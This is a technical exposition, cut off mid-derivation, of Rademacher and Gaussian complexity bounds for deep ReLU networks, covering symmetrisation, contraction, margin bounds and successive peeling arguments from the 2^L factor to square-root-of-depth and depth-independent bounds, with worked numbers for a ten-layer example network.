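# Rademacher and Gaussian complexity bounds for deep networks, and why peeling layer by layer makes them loose

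## How Rademacher and Gaussian complexity bound the error on new data

Rademacher complexity and Gaussian complexity measure how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Statistical learning theory uses them to bound the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data. *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002) and *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) set out the method in roughly the form still used today.

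The method works very well for linear models but mostly fails for deep neural networks. The standard argument, called peeling, removes a network's layers one at a time and multiplies the bound by the size of each. The product is usually far above any real network's error rate. In their graduate textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) describe the bounds for large networks as often huge and therefore vacuous. A vacuous bound guarantees only what is true of any model, such as an error rate below 150 per cent.

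### Fitting noise

The training sample consists of m examples, each an input with its label, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1. The generalisation gap of a function is its expected loss on new data minus its average loss on the training sample.

If a single function is fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the gap between its training and test loss within 0.0073 in either direction with probability 99 per cent when m = 50,000. This does not hold for a trained function, because training uses the sample to choose it and favours functions that happen to do well on that sample. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training and test loss are close for every function in the class, and so for whichever one training picks. For a finite class, this guarantee is only slightly weaker. The lecture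 notes *Generalization* (2024) give a gap of at most $\sqrt{(\ln N + \ln(2/\delta))/2m}$ for N functions with probability 1 − δ, which for 100 functions is 0.0100. But the weights of a neural network range over infinitely many values, so the bound has to use a measure of the class's richness other than the number of functions.

The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on a sample $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is

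$$\hat R_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \, \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i f(x_i),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are independent signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and "sup" means the largest value that any function in the class achieves (or approaches). Averaging over samples as well gives the expected complexity $R_m(F)$. Gaussian complexity, $\hat G_S(F)$, is the same quantity with independent standard normal variables $g_i$ in place of the signs. Conventions differ, and the differences matter when comparing constants. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, use the form above. Bartlett and Mendelson put 2/m in front and take the absolute value of the sum, so their numbers are at least twice as large.

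The connection with noise is clearest for classifiers that output only +1 or −1. If we treat the signs $\sigma_i$ as coin-flip labels, the average of $\sigma_i f(x_i)$ is 1 minus twice the fraction of labels that f gets wrong. A complexity of 0.2 therefore means that the best function in the class for each set of coin flips gets 60 per cent of them right on average. A class with a single function has complexity 0, and a class that can produce every possible labelling of the sample has complexity 1. A class containing only the constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$, or 0.0036 at m = 50,000, because it can only match whichever label is in the majority.

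### From noise to a guarantee

A short argument called symmetrisation proves that this quantity bounds the gap. Let F now be the class of losses, which contains one function for each model, mapping an example z to the model's loss on z. Let Φ be the largest generalisation gap in the class. Replacing one training example changes Φ by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity deviates from its mean, then gives $\Phi \le \mathbb{E}\,\Phi + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$ with probability at least 1 − δ.

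It remains to bound the mean of Φ. Imagine a second sample $z'_1, \dots, z'_m$ from the same distribution, the "ghost sample". The expected loss of f equals the average, over ghost samples, of its loss on the ghost sample. Moving that average outside the supremum can only make the expression larger, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi \;\le\; \mathbb{E} \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \big(f(z'_i) - f(z_i)\big).$$

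Each $z_i$ has the same distribution as its ghost $z'_i$, so swapping the two leaves the expectation unchanged. A swap flips the sign of the i-th term. One can therefore insert a random sign $\sigma_i$ in front of every term for free, and then split the supremum of the difference into two suprema, one for each sample. Both are equal to $R_m(F)$. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

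$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 2R_m(F) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Bandeira and colleagues also state a version with the empirical complexity, which depends only on the data at hand. The middle term of this bound is $2\hat R_S(F)$ and the last term is $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$. At m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.022, so whether the bound is useful depends almost entirely on the complexity.

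For ±1 classifiers the error indicator is (1 − yf(x))/2, where y is the label, and the half cancels the factor of 2. So the error rate exceeds the training error by at most $R_m$ of the classifiers themselves plus the small term. A class that can fit any labels, including coin flips, has complexity 1, so the bound is at least 1, which is trivial for an error rate, however well the classifiers do on real labels.

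Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, states the corresponding result for Gaussian complexity: the factor 2 becomes $\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 2.51, and the last term stays the same. The change from signs to normal variables rarely matters much. *Learning with Stochastic Orders* (2022), citing an exercise in Martin Wainwright's textbook on high-dimensional statistics, gives

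$$\frac{G}{2\sqrt{\ln m}} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; G.$$

*Higher degree sum-of-squares relaxations robust against oblivious outliers* (2022) reproduces a two-line proof of the right-hand inequality. A normal variable is a random sign times an independent magnitude with mean $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and replacing the magnitudes by their mean inside the supremum can only lower the result. So Rademacher complexity is at most about 1.25 times Gaussian complexity. The bound on Gaussian complexity in terms of Rademacher complexity has a logarithmic factor, which is 6.6 at m = 50,000, and some classes do incur such a factor. One example is the class of all functions whose absolute values on the sample add up to at most 1. The function that correlates best with the noise puts all its weight on the noise value of largest magnitude. That magnitude is always 1 for random signs but grows like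 $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ for normal variables. The example also shows that Bandeira and colleagues print the comparison the wrong way round, with the two complexities swapped. Bartlett and Mendelson had a factor of $\ln m$ in the bound on Gaussian complexity, which the later statement improves to its square root.

In principle, one could compute the complexity directly instead of deriving a bound on it. Bartlett and Mendelson show that a single draw of random signs already gives a good estimate when the functions take values between −1 and 1. But computing the supremum requires finding the function in the class that best fits the noise, and this optimisation is hard for neural networks. They therefore proposed bounding the complexity of a complicated class through the simpler classes that make it up.

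### Contraction and the margin

The main tool for this is the contraction inequality. A function φ has Lipschitz constant ρ if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of ρ. Applying such a φ to the output of every function in a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most ρ: $\hat R_S(\varphi \circ F) \le \rho\, \hat R_S(F)$. The function φ may differ from one example to the next, so the inequality can be applied to a loss that depends on each example's label.

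The proof removes φ from one example at a time. With ρ = 1 and every sign but the last fixed, averaging over the two values of the last sign gives half the supremum, over pairs of functions f and g, of an expression that contains $\varphi(f(x_m)) - \varphi(g(x_m))$. The Lipschitz property bounds this difference by $|f(x_m) - g(x_m)|$. Since f and g range over the same class and can be swapped, dropping the absolute value does not change the supremum. This removes φ from the last example, and repeating the step removes it from the others.

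With absolute values inside the supremum, the contraction inequality needs φ(0) = 0 and an extra factor of 2, since the largest absolute value may come from a positive or a negative sum and the proof must account for both. Norms of vector-valued sums add the same factor, so it reappears at every layer when one peels a network. For Gaussian complexity, Maurer notes that contraction holds without the extra factor, and also for maps φ from one Euclidean space to another.

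Contraction doesn't apply to the error rate directly, because the error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. The way round is the margin, which measures how far the score of the correct class exceeds the best other score. With labels ±1 and a single score f(x), the convention is to use yf(x). The margin loss with parameter γ is 1 when this margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 at γ, and stays at 0 beyond. It is never below the error indicator and its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

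$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \text{average margin loss on the sample} + \frac{2}{\gamma}\hat R_S(F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The complexity term does not depend on the labels, because a random sign times a fixed label is still a random sign. A larger γ shrinks this term but makes more training examples count as partly wrong.

The formula requires a γ chosen in advance. Koltchinskii and Panchenko proved a version that holds for all γ between 0 and 1 at once, so one can choose γ after training. This version has a larger constant and an extra term that grows only like the square root of log log(1/γ). They also showed that the bound's 1/γ growth cannot be made slower in general. This growth rate was a large improvement for networks, since Peter Bartlett's 1998 bound grew like $1/\gamma^L$ for L layers. With L = 10 and γ = 0.1, that factor is ten billion, compared with ten in Koltchinskii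 and Panchenko's bound.

### Linear predictors, where the bound is good

Consider the linear predictors $x \mapsto w \cdot x$ with weight norm at most M, on inputs of norm at most B. For a given draw of signs, the best w points along the vector $\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$ and has length M, so

$$\hat R_S = \frac{M}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i x_i\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{M}{m}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i x_i\Big\|^2} = \frac{M}{m}\sqrt{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{BM}{\sqrt m}.$$

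The middle step uses Jensen's inequality. In the next step, the cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\, x_i \cdot x_j$ average to zero because the signs are independent, which leaves only the squared lengths. Bartlett and Mendelson point out that the argument works for any independent noise with mean zero and variance one, so the same bound holds for Gaussian complexity.

With B = M = 1 and m = 50,000 the value is 0.0045. If every training example has a margin of at least 0.1, the average margin loss is zero and the complexity term is 2 × 0.0045/0.1 = 0.089. Adding the confidence term of 0.022, the theorem guarantees an error rate below about 11 per cent. Margins of at least 0.5 lower this bound to 4 per cent, while margins of only 0.01 raise it to 92 per cent. The bound therefore depends on the ratio of M to γ, not on the size of w alone.

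This derivation is nearly tight. By Khintchine's inequality, the Jensen step loosens the bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and the last step is exact when all the inputs have norm B. The bound does not depend on the input dimension. Bartlett and Mendelson use this for kernel methods, which are linear predictors in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Golowich and colleagues take the linear case as the model for networks, where they want a bound that depends on the size of the weights and not on their number.

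The older theory did depend on the number of weights. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and the classical bound on the gap is a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$ for VC dimension d and m examples. For networks, d grows with both the number of weights and the depth. Even if we count only the weights, 90,100 weights and 50,000 examples make $\sqrt{d/m}$ equal to 1.34 before any constant, which is useless as a bound because a gap in error rates can't exceed 1. Golowich and colleagues observe that VC bounds can become trivial once the parameters outnumber the examples, as they normally do in modern networks. Koltchinskii and Panchenko had similarly complained in 2002 that the VC dimension in neural network learning can be very large or even infinite. Shrinking all the weights doesn't reduce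 the VC dimension, because it depends on which labellings are possible and not on how large the weights must be to produce them. The obvious next step was to try bounds based on norms, which do measure the size of the weights.

### Matrix norms and covering numbers

The weights of a network layer form a matrix, and a matrix has many norms. Most of them come from its singular values. A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Take

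$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$. It stretches the direction (1, 1) the most.

| Quantity | Definition | Value for W |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | largest singular value | 6.71 |
| Frobenius norm | square root of the sum of squared entries | 7.07 |
| Trace norm | sum of the singular values | 8.94 |
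| (2,1) norm, by rows | sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows | 9.40 |
| Rank | number of non-zero singular values | 2 |

The spectral norm is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's linear map. The Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least the spectral norm, and for a matrix of rank r it is at most $\sqrt r$ times the spectral norm. It reaches that maximum when all the non-zero singular values are equal. The Schatten p-norm, the p-norm of the list of singular values, covers three rows of the table: p = 1 gives the trace norm, p = 2 the Frobenius norm and p = ∞ the spectral norm. Below p = 1 it no longer obeys the triangle inequality, so it is called a quasi-norm. Its p-th power is the sum of the singular values each raised to the power p, which tends to the rank as p goes to 0. For W this sum is 2.29 at p = 0.1 and 2.03 at p = 0.01.

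Covering numbers give a second way to bound Rademacher complexity. The distance between two functions is their root-mean-square difference on the sample, and the covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together cover the class. Replacing a function with the centre of its ball changes its correlation with any signs by at most ε, so it remains only to bound the complexity of the finite set of centres. Massart's lemma bounds this by $c\sqrt{2 \ln N/m}$ if no centre has root-mean-square size above c. Together, these give $\hat R_S \le \varepsilon + c\sqrt{2 \ln N(\varepsilon)/m}$ for every ε. Richard Dudley's refinement uses a sequence of finer and finer covers and replaces the single radius with an integral of $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}$. Covering numbers also give lower bounds. *Higher degree sum-of-squares relaxations robust against oblivious outliers* includes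 an inequality showing that Gaussian complexity is at least $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)}/(2\sqrt m)$ for every ε. However, a careless choice of cover can make the upper bound loose. For linear predictors with B = M = 1 in 100 dimensions, at most $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^{100}$ balls suffice, and the best choice of ε then gives a bound of about 0.155 at m = 50,000, compared with 0.0045 from the direct calculation.

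### The example network

Later sections evaluate their bounds on one fixed network, so that the numbers are comparable. It computes

$$x \mapsto W_{10}\,\sigma(W_9\,\sigma(\cdots \sigma(W_1 x)\cdots)),$$

where σ now stands for the ReLU, the function that replaces negative entries by zero and leaves the others alone. The depth L, meaning the number of weight matrices, is 10. The input dimension and the width h are both 100, the inputs have norm at most B = 1, and there are m = 50,000 training examples. The loss takes values between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz in the network's output.

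Each of the nine square matrices has spectral norm 1 and r equal non-zero singular values, with r = 100 in one version and r = 10 in the other. When r = 100, every singular value is 1 and the Frobenius norm of each matrix is 10. When r = 10, each matrix maps its input to a 10-dimensional subspace and has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The last layer $W_{10}$ is a row vector of norm 1. The network has 90,100 weights, as in the VC calculation above.

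By design, neither the layers nor the ReLU stretch their inputs, so the network's output always lies between −1 and 1. Real trained layers usually have larger spectral norms and unequal singular values. A bound covers the whole class of networks, including this one, that obey the same limits on depth, width and norms (and on rank, if the bound uses it). Since no output exceeds 1 in absolute value, the Rademacher complexity can't exceed 1, and any larger value is vacuous. A useful low reference point is 0.0045, the value for a linear predictor that stretches its inputs no more than this network does. Most of the values in later sections omit constants and logarithms, so a difference between 0.005 and 5,000 is meaningful, but one between 0.5 and 2 is not.

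## Peeling one layer at a time, from a factor of 2^L to the square root of depth

For a linear predictor, a limit on the norm of the weights controls the complexity whatever the number of inputs. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, asked whether limits on the norms of the layers could do the same for ReLU networks of any width. If layer j has Frobenius norm at most $M_j$, their answer is

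$$\hat R_S \;\le\; \frac{2^{L-1}\, B \prod_{j=1}^{L} M_j}{\sqrt m}.$$

With L = 1, this is the linear bound of the previous section. The bound does not depend on the width h. It depends on the depth through the product of norms and through the factor $2^{L-1}$, which would make the bound useless for deep networks even if every $M_j$ were 1. Later work removed nearly all of this factor, but the product has been much harder to remove.

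### The 2015 recursion

From here on, $[z]_+$ denotes the ReLU, to keep it distinct from the random signs $\sigma_i$. Consider networks $f$ of depth $d$ whose last layer is a single row of norm 1 and whose other layers stay within their limits. Let $T_d$ be the average, over the signs, of the largest value of $\big|\frac1m\sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i)\big|$ among these networks. The complexity of the full class is then $M_L T_L$, and we need to bound $T_{d+1}$ in terms of $T_d$.

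Write a network of depth d + 1 as $w \cdot [W_d\, g(x)]_+$, where g(x) is the output of the layers below $W_d$ (or x itself when d = 1). First, pull out the last layer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_i \sigma_i\, w\cdot[W_d\, g(x_i)]_+ \;=\; w \cdot \sum_i \sigma_i [W_d\, g(x_i)]_+ \;\le\; \Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i [W_d\, g(x_i)]_+\Big\|,$$

with equality when w points along the vector on the right. Since the supremum includes that w, this step loses nothing.

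Next, deal with the matrix $W_d$. Let $v_j$ be its rows and $u_j$ the unit vectors in the same directions. The ReLU is positive-homogeneous, meaning that $[cz]_+ = c\,[z]_+$ for every c ≥ 0, so the length of each row comes out in front:

$$\Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i [W_d\, g(x_i)]_+\Big\|^2 = \sum_j \|v_j\|^2 \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i [u_j\cdot g(x_i)]_+\Big)^2.$$

The Frobenius limit caps the sum of the $\|v_j\|^2$ at $M_d^2$. The largest value therefore comes from giving one row norm $M_d$ in the best direction and setting all other rows to zero, so the supremum equals $M_d \sup_{u,g} \big|\sum_i \sigma_i [u \cdot g(x_i)]_+\big|$, with u ranging over unit vectors. The width drops out at this step, which is again exact.

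Finally, remove the ReLU by contraction, in the version for absolute values:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{u,g}\Big|\sum_i \sigma_i [u\cdot g(x_i)]_+\Big| \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{u,g}\Big|\sum_i \sigma_i\, u\cdot g(x_i)\Big|.$$

The function $u \cdot g(x)$ is a network of depth d whose last layer is a row of norm 1, so $T_{d+1} \le 2 M_d T_d$. The recursion starts at $T_1 = \mathbb{E}\|\sum_i \sigma_i x_i\|/m$, which is at most $B/\sqrt m$ by the linear calculation. A network of depth L has L − 1 ReLU layers, so repeating the step L − 1 times gives the bound.

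Later papers, including that of Golowich and colleagues, usually quote the factor as $2^L$. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) lists the squared form, a product over all L layers of four times the squared Frobenius norm. The 2015 theorem has $2^{L-1}$ and an extra $\sqrt 2$ from a looser estimate for the first layer. These differences matter little for the example network. With r = 100, nine layers have Frobenius norm 10 and the last has norm 1, so the product is $10^9$ and the bound is $512 \times 10^9/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, about 2.3 × 10⁹. The $2^L$ form gives about 5 × 10⁹. With r = 10, the product falls to 31,600 and the bound to about 72,000. The true complexity is at most 1 for both values of r.

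### The source of the factor 2

Within one step of the recursion, only the contraction is inexact, and its factor of 2 comes from the absolute value. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Comparison inequality for Rademacher processes* bounds the largest absolute value by the largest positive part plus the largest negative part. These two parts have equal averages, which gives the factor of 2, but adding them overcounts because the largest absolute value is just the larger of the two.

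If the class contained −f along with every f, the absolute value would change nothing and the 2 would disappear. The class has this symmetry before the ReLU, because one can replace u by −u, but loses it afterwards, because every output is non-negative. Neyshabur and colleagues avoid the factor for odd activation functions, which satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z) and so exclude the ReLU, but they limit the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit instead of the Frobenius norm.

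They also give a small example in which the ReLU increases the complexity. Take three data points and the functions whose values on them are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) or a mixture of the two. For the signs (−1, −1, +1) and their opposites, every function in the class has a signed sum of 0. For the other six sign patterns, the best sum is 2 in absolute value, so the average is 1.5. Allowing the functions' negatives in the mixtures doesn't change this average, but it adds (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0.5, 0, 0). That function's sum is 0.5 in absolute value on the two patterns that previously gave 0, so the average rises to 1.625, a factor of 13/12. A recursion of this form therefore can't hold with a factor of 1 per layer. Golowich and colleagues go further and describe the 2 in the contraction step as generally unavoidable, citing Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand's textbook on probability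 in Banach spaces.

The one-row step also has a condition, because it depends on the Frobenius norm, which limits the combined size of all the rows. The 2015 theorem covers a family of norms, each computed by taking the p-norm of the weights entering each unit and then the q-norm of those numbers across units. Each layer contributes a factor of h to the power $1 - 1/p - 1/q$ when that exponent is positive, and no width factor otherwise. The Frobenius norm has p = q = 2, so the exponent is zero and there is no width factor. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) instead limits each row separately to norm 1, and peels a sequential version of Rademacher complexity suited to online learning. Every row can then point in the best direction at full length, so the squared supremum is a sum of h equal terms and each layer contributes a factor of $\sqrt h$. For h =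 100 that is a factor of 10 per layer, the same as the Frobenius norm of a matrix with 100 unit rows.

The recursion also needs the inputs to stay the same from one step to the next. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this fails in adversarial training, where the loss uses the worst small perturbation of each input. That perturbation depends on the network, so removing a layer changes the sample as well as the function, and $T_{d+1}$ and $T_d$ are no longer computed on the same data. The paper therefore uses covering numbers, and its bound depends on the width $h$ again, growing like $h\sqrt{L \log L}$ times the product of Frobenius norms.

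The bound depends on the layer norms only through their product, which is harmless because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by c > 0 and dividing the next by c leaves the function unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues use this invariance to cover weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights. For a given product, the sum is smallest when all layers have equal norms. In the example network with r = 100, the squared layer norms add up to 901, and rebalancing the layers reduces the sum to 631. A limit of 631 on the sum therefore allows the same product of $10^9$.

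### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich and colleagues keep the factor 2 in every step but change what it multiplies. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

$$m \hat R_S = \mathbb{E}\sup_f \sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i) \;\le\; \frac1\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\sup_f \exp\Big(\lambda \sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i)\Big).$$

Peeling inside the expectation on the right still produces a factor of 2 for each layer, but these factors are now inside a logarithm, where $2^L$ becomes $L \ln 2$.

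For this to work, the layer has to come off inside the exponential. Their peeling lemma allows this for any function G that is convex, increasing and non-negative, and for any class of vector-valued functions f:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f,\ \|W\|_F\le M} G\Big(\Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i [W f(x_i)]_+\Big\|\Big) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{f} G\Big(M\Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i)\Big\|\Big).$$

The proof reuses the steps above in a different order. Since G is increasing, the supremum over W is again attained by putting all the weight in one row v of norm M, which leaves $G\big(\big|\sum_i\sigma_i[v\cdot f(x_i)]_+\big|\big)$. Since G is non-negative, $G(|z|) \le G(z) + G(-z)$, and the two terms have equal averages because the signs are symmetric. This removes the absolute value and produces the factor of 2. A version of contraction from Ledoux and Talagrand's book, which holds inside any convex increasing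 function, then removes the ReLU without adding another factor. Finally, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds $v \cdot \sum_i \sigma_i f(x_i)$ by M times the length of the sum.

Now take G to be an exponential and peel all the layers. Writing $M = \prod_j M_j$ for the product of the limits, and $Z = M\|\sum_i\sigma_i x_i\|$, one arrives at

$$m\hat R_S \;\le\; \frac1\lambda\ln\big(2^L\, \mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda Z}\big) \;=\; \frac{L\ln 2}{\lambda} + \mathbb{E}Z + \frac1\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda(Z - \mathbb{E}Z)}.$$

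(Only L − 1 of the factors are needed, but the paper rounds up to L.) Z now depends only on the data and the signs. Its mean is at most $M\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}$, by the same calculation as for linear predictors.

The last term measures how far Z deviates from its mean. Flipping one sign $\sigma_i$ changes Z by at most $2M\|x_i\|$. Because the signs are also independent, Z is sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance $v = M^2\sum_i\|x_i\|^2$. The last term is then at most $\lambda v/2$.

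The choice of λ balances $L\ln 2/\lambda$, which falls with λ, against $\lambda v/2$, which rises. The best value is $\lambda = \sqrt{2L\ln 2/v}$, and the two terms together come to $\sqrt{2L\ln 2}\cdot\sqrt v$. This gives their Theorem 1:

$$\hat R_S \;\le\; \frac{B\,\big(\sqrt{2L\ln 2} + 1\big)\prod_{j=1}^L M_j}{\sqrt m}.$$

For a network with ten layers, all norms equal to 1, inputs of norm 1 and m = 50,000, the mean of Z is at most 224. The old argument, in its $2^L$ form, multiplies this by 1,024 and gets 229,000. In the new argument, the ten factors of 2 add 416 and the deviation term adds another 416, for a total of 1,056. At L = 100, the old argument multiplies the 224 by about 10³⁰ and the new one by 12.8. The new argument works because the length of the noise sum is rarely far from its mean. The average of $e^{\lambda Z}$ then behaves much like the exponential of the average, and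 doubling it has the same effect as shifting Z by a constant.

For the example network, the factor is 4.72. Theorem 1 gives a bound of 2 × 10⁷ with r = 100 and about 670 with r = 10. Both are roughly a hundred times smaller than the corresponding 2015 bounds, but still vacuous.

Choosing a G that grows faster than the exponential does not seem to improve on $\sqrt L$. Its inverse would grow more slowly, which helps, but Golowich and colleagues point out that the argument also needs control of the average of $G(\|\sum_i\sigma_i x_i\|)$, which is difficult for such functions. The noise sum can have roughly normal tails, so G can grow at most about as fast as $e^{cz^2}$ for a small c, and the inverse of that function at $2^L$ is again of order $\sqrt L$.

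### Other norms and other layers

The same method works when the sum of the absolute weights in each row, its 1-norm, is at most $M_j$. The lemma then uses the largest coordinate of the noise sum in place of its length. The largest coordinate comes from a single row anyway, so the proof needs no positive homogeneity and covers any 1-Lipschitz activation function that maps 0 to 0. With n input dimensions, Golowich and colleagues get

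$$\hat R_S \;\le\; \frac{2B\sqrt{L + 1 + \ln n}\,\prod_{j=1}^L M_j}{\sqrt m}.$$

For the example network with r = 100, this bound can be very good or very bad, depending on how each row spreads its weight. All singular values of each square matrix are 1, so every row has Euclidean length 1, but its 1-norm can be anywhere from 1 to 10. If every layer is the identity matrix and the last row has a single non-zero entry, all ten limits are 1 and the bound is 0.035, which is a useful guarantee. If every row spreads its weight evenly over 100 entries, the bound is 3.5 × 10⁸. The two networks have the same singular values in every layer, and Theorem 1 gives the same bound for both, 2 × 10⁷.

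Convolutional layers cause a different problem. Each one applies a small set of weights at many positions in an image, so writing the layer as an ordinary matrix repeats those weights for every position and inflates the Frobenius norm. Wang and Ma (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*, found that applying Theorem 1 directly introduces the square root of the width for each convolutional layer. To avoid this, they derived a separate estimate in terms of the shared weights.

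Peeling inside an exponential remains the standard tool. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (November 2026) restates the lemma and uses it to get a depth factor of $\sqrt{L + 2 + \ln(d+1)}$ for inputs of dimension $d$. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) bounds the complexity for a broad range of activations, including non-homogeneous ones. Up to logarithms, the explicit dependence of its bound on depth is at most $\sqrt L$ in the favourable case and $L$ otherwise.

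### Depth independence through a rank-1 layer

Even a factor of $\sqrt L$ is sometimes too large. Consider a network whose first layer has a single output and whose later layers each multiply by one positive number. A ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, so the network computes $c\,[w\cdot x]_+$ however many layers it has, where $c$ is the product of the later layers' multipliers. Its complexity is that of a linear predictor, with no dependence on $L$. Golowich and colleagues take this as a sign that a satisfactory bound should not depend on depth when the norms are suitably constrained, and they prove such a bound.

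They motivate it with another toy case. Suppose there are no activation functions and every matrix is diagonal with Frobenius norm at most 1. The network multiplies each input coordinate by a product of L diagonal entries, and when L is large this product is tiny unless nearly all of the entries are close to 1 in absolute value. Each matrix can have only one such entry, because the squares of its entries sum to at most 1. So if the output is not to vanish, nearly all the matrices must have their large entry in the same position and be close to rank 1.

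For general networks, similar reasoning gives a weaker claim, about only one layer. Suppose the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ. A non-trivial output requires some such lower bound, because no output can exceed B times that product. Let M again be the upper bound on the product of the Frobenius norms. Each layer's ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is at least 1, and the product of all the ratios is at most M/Γ. The smallest ratio among the first k layers is therefore at most $(M/\Gamma)^{1/k}$, which approaches 1 as k grows. A ratio of exactly 1 means that the matrix has rank 1.

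The next step replaces that matrix by its leading singular component, the rank-1 matrix that keeps only the largest singular value. The spectral norm of the difference is the second singular value, which is at most $\sqrt{\|W\|_F^2 - \|W\|^2}$. The other layers can stretch this error by no more than their spectral norms, so no output moves by more than

$$B\prod_j\|W_j\| \cdot 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\Gamma)}{k}}.$$

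A rank-1 layer passes only one number to the layers above it, so the modified network is a network of depth at most k with one output, followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable. The bound can allow every Lipschitz function in its place, so the number of layers that computed it doesn't matter. The logarithm of the covering number of Lipschitz functions on an interval grows only like 1/ε. Golowich and colleagues show that composing a class with all of these functions multiplies its complexity by at most a constant times $\ln^{3/2} m$, apart from the Lipschitz constant and a small additive term.

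What remains is to choose k. The complexity of the lower part grows like $\sqrt{k/m}$, and the replacement error shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)/k}$. Leaving logarithms aside, the two balance when k is near $\sqrt m$, and both are then of order $m^{-1/4}$. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, and again without the logarithms in m, the result is of order

$$B\prod_{j=1}^L M_j\cdot\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\Gamma)}{\sqrt m}},\ \sqrt{\frac Lm}\right\}.$$

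The first term does not depend explicitly on depth, but it shrinks much more slowly as the sample size grows. Halving it takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for the second.

At m = 50,000 the balancing value of k is in the hundreds, so a ten-layer network is far too shallow to benefit. Adding layers to the example network would not help either. With r = 100, each additional square layer multiplies M/Γ by 10, so ln(M/Γ) grows in proportion to depth and the first term exceeds the second at every depth. The first term is smaller only for very deep networks in which almost all layers are nearly rank 1. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption of a bounded product quite restrictive in practice, and note that Frobenius norms of 2 in every layer already make the bound grow like $2^L$.

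*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) restricts the class in another way, by considering only networks close to their random starting weights. It controls the Lipschitz constants of these networks to obtain a Rademacher bound with no explicit dependence on depth.

### Peeling in blocks

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removes the square root of depth in the opposite situation, when the layers are far from rank 1, and keeps the $1/\sqrt m$ rate. He starts from a weakness in the sub-Gaussian step of the 2018 proof. That proof peels every layer before considering random deviations, and by then the product of all the Frobenius norms multiplies the noise. But the spectral norms of the first d layers limit those layers' outputs, and they may be much smaller than the Frobenius norms, so the intermediate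 quantities can deviate much less than the 2018 proof allows.

Let $P_d$ be the product of the Frobenius limits of the first d layers, $S_d$ the product of their spectral limits, and $\rho_d = S_d/P_d$. This ratio starts at $\rho_0 = 1$ and never increases with d. Let $Z_d$ be the largest length of $\frac1m\sum_i\sigma_i f(x_i)$ over all functions f computed by the first d layers. Each output $f(x_i)$ has length at most $B S_d$, so flipping one sign changes $Z_d$ by at most $2BS_d/m$. Hence $Z_d$ is sub-Gaussian with variance at most $B^2S_d^2/m$.

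Now peel only the k layers above layer d. The peeling lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda Z_{d+k}}{P_{d+k}}\Big) \;\le\; 2^k\,\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda Z_d}{P_d}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by λ, and using Jensen's inequality on the left and the sub-Gaussian property on the right leads to

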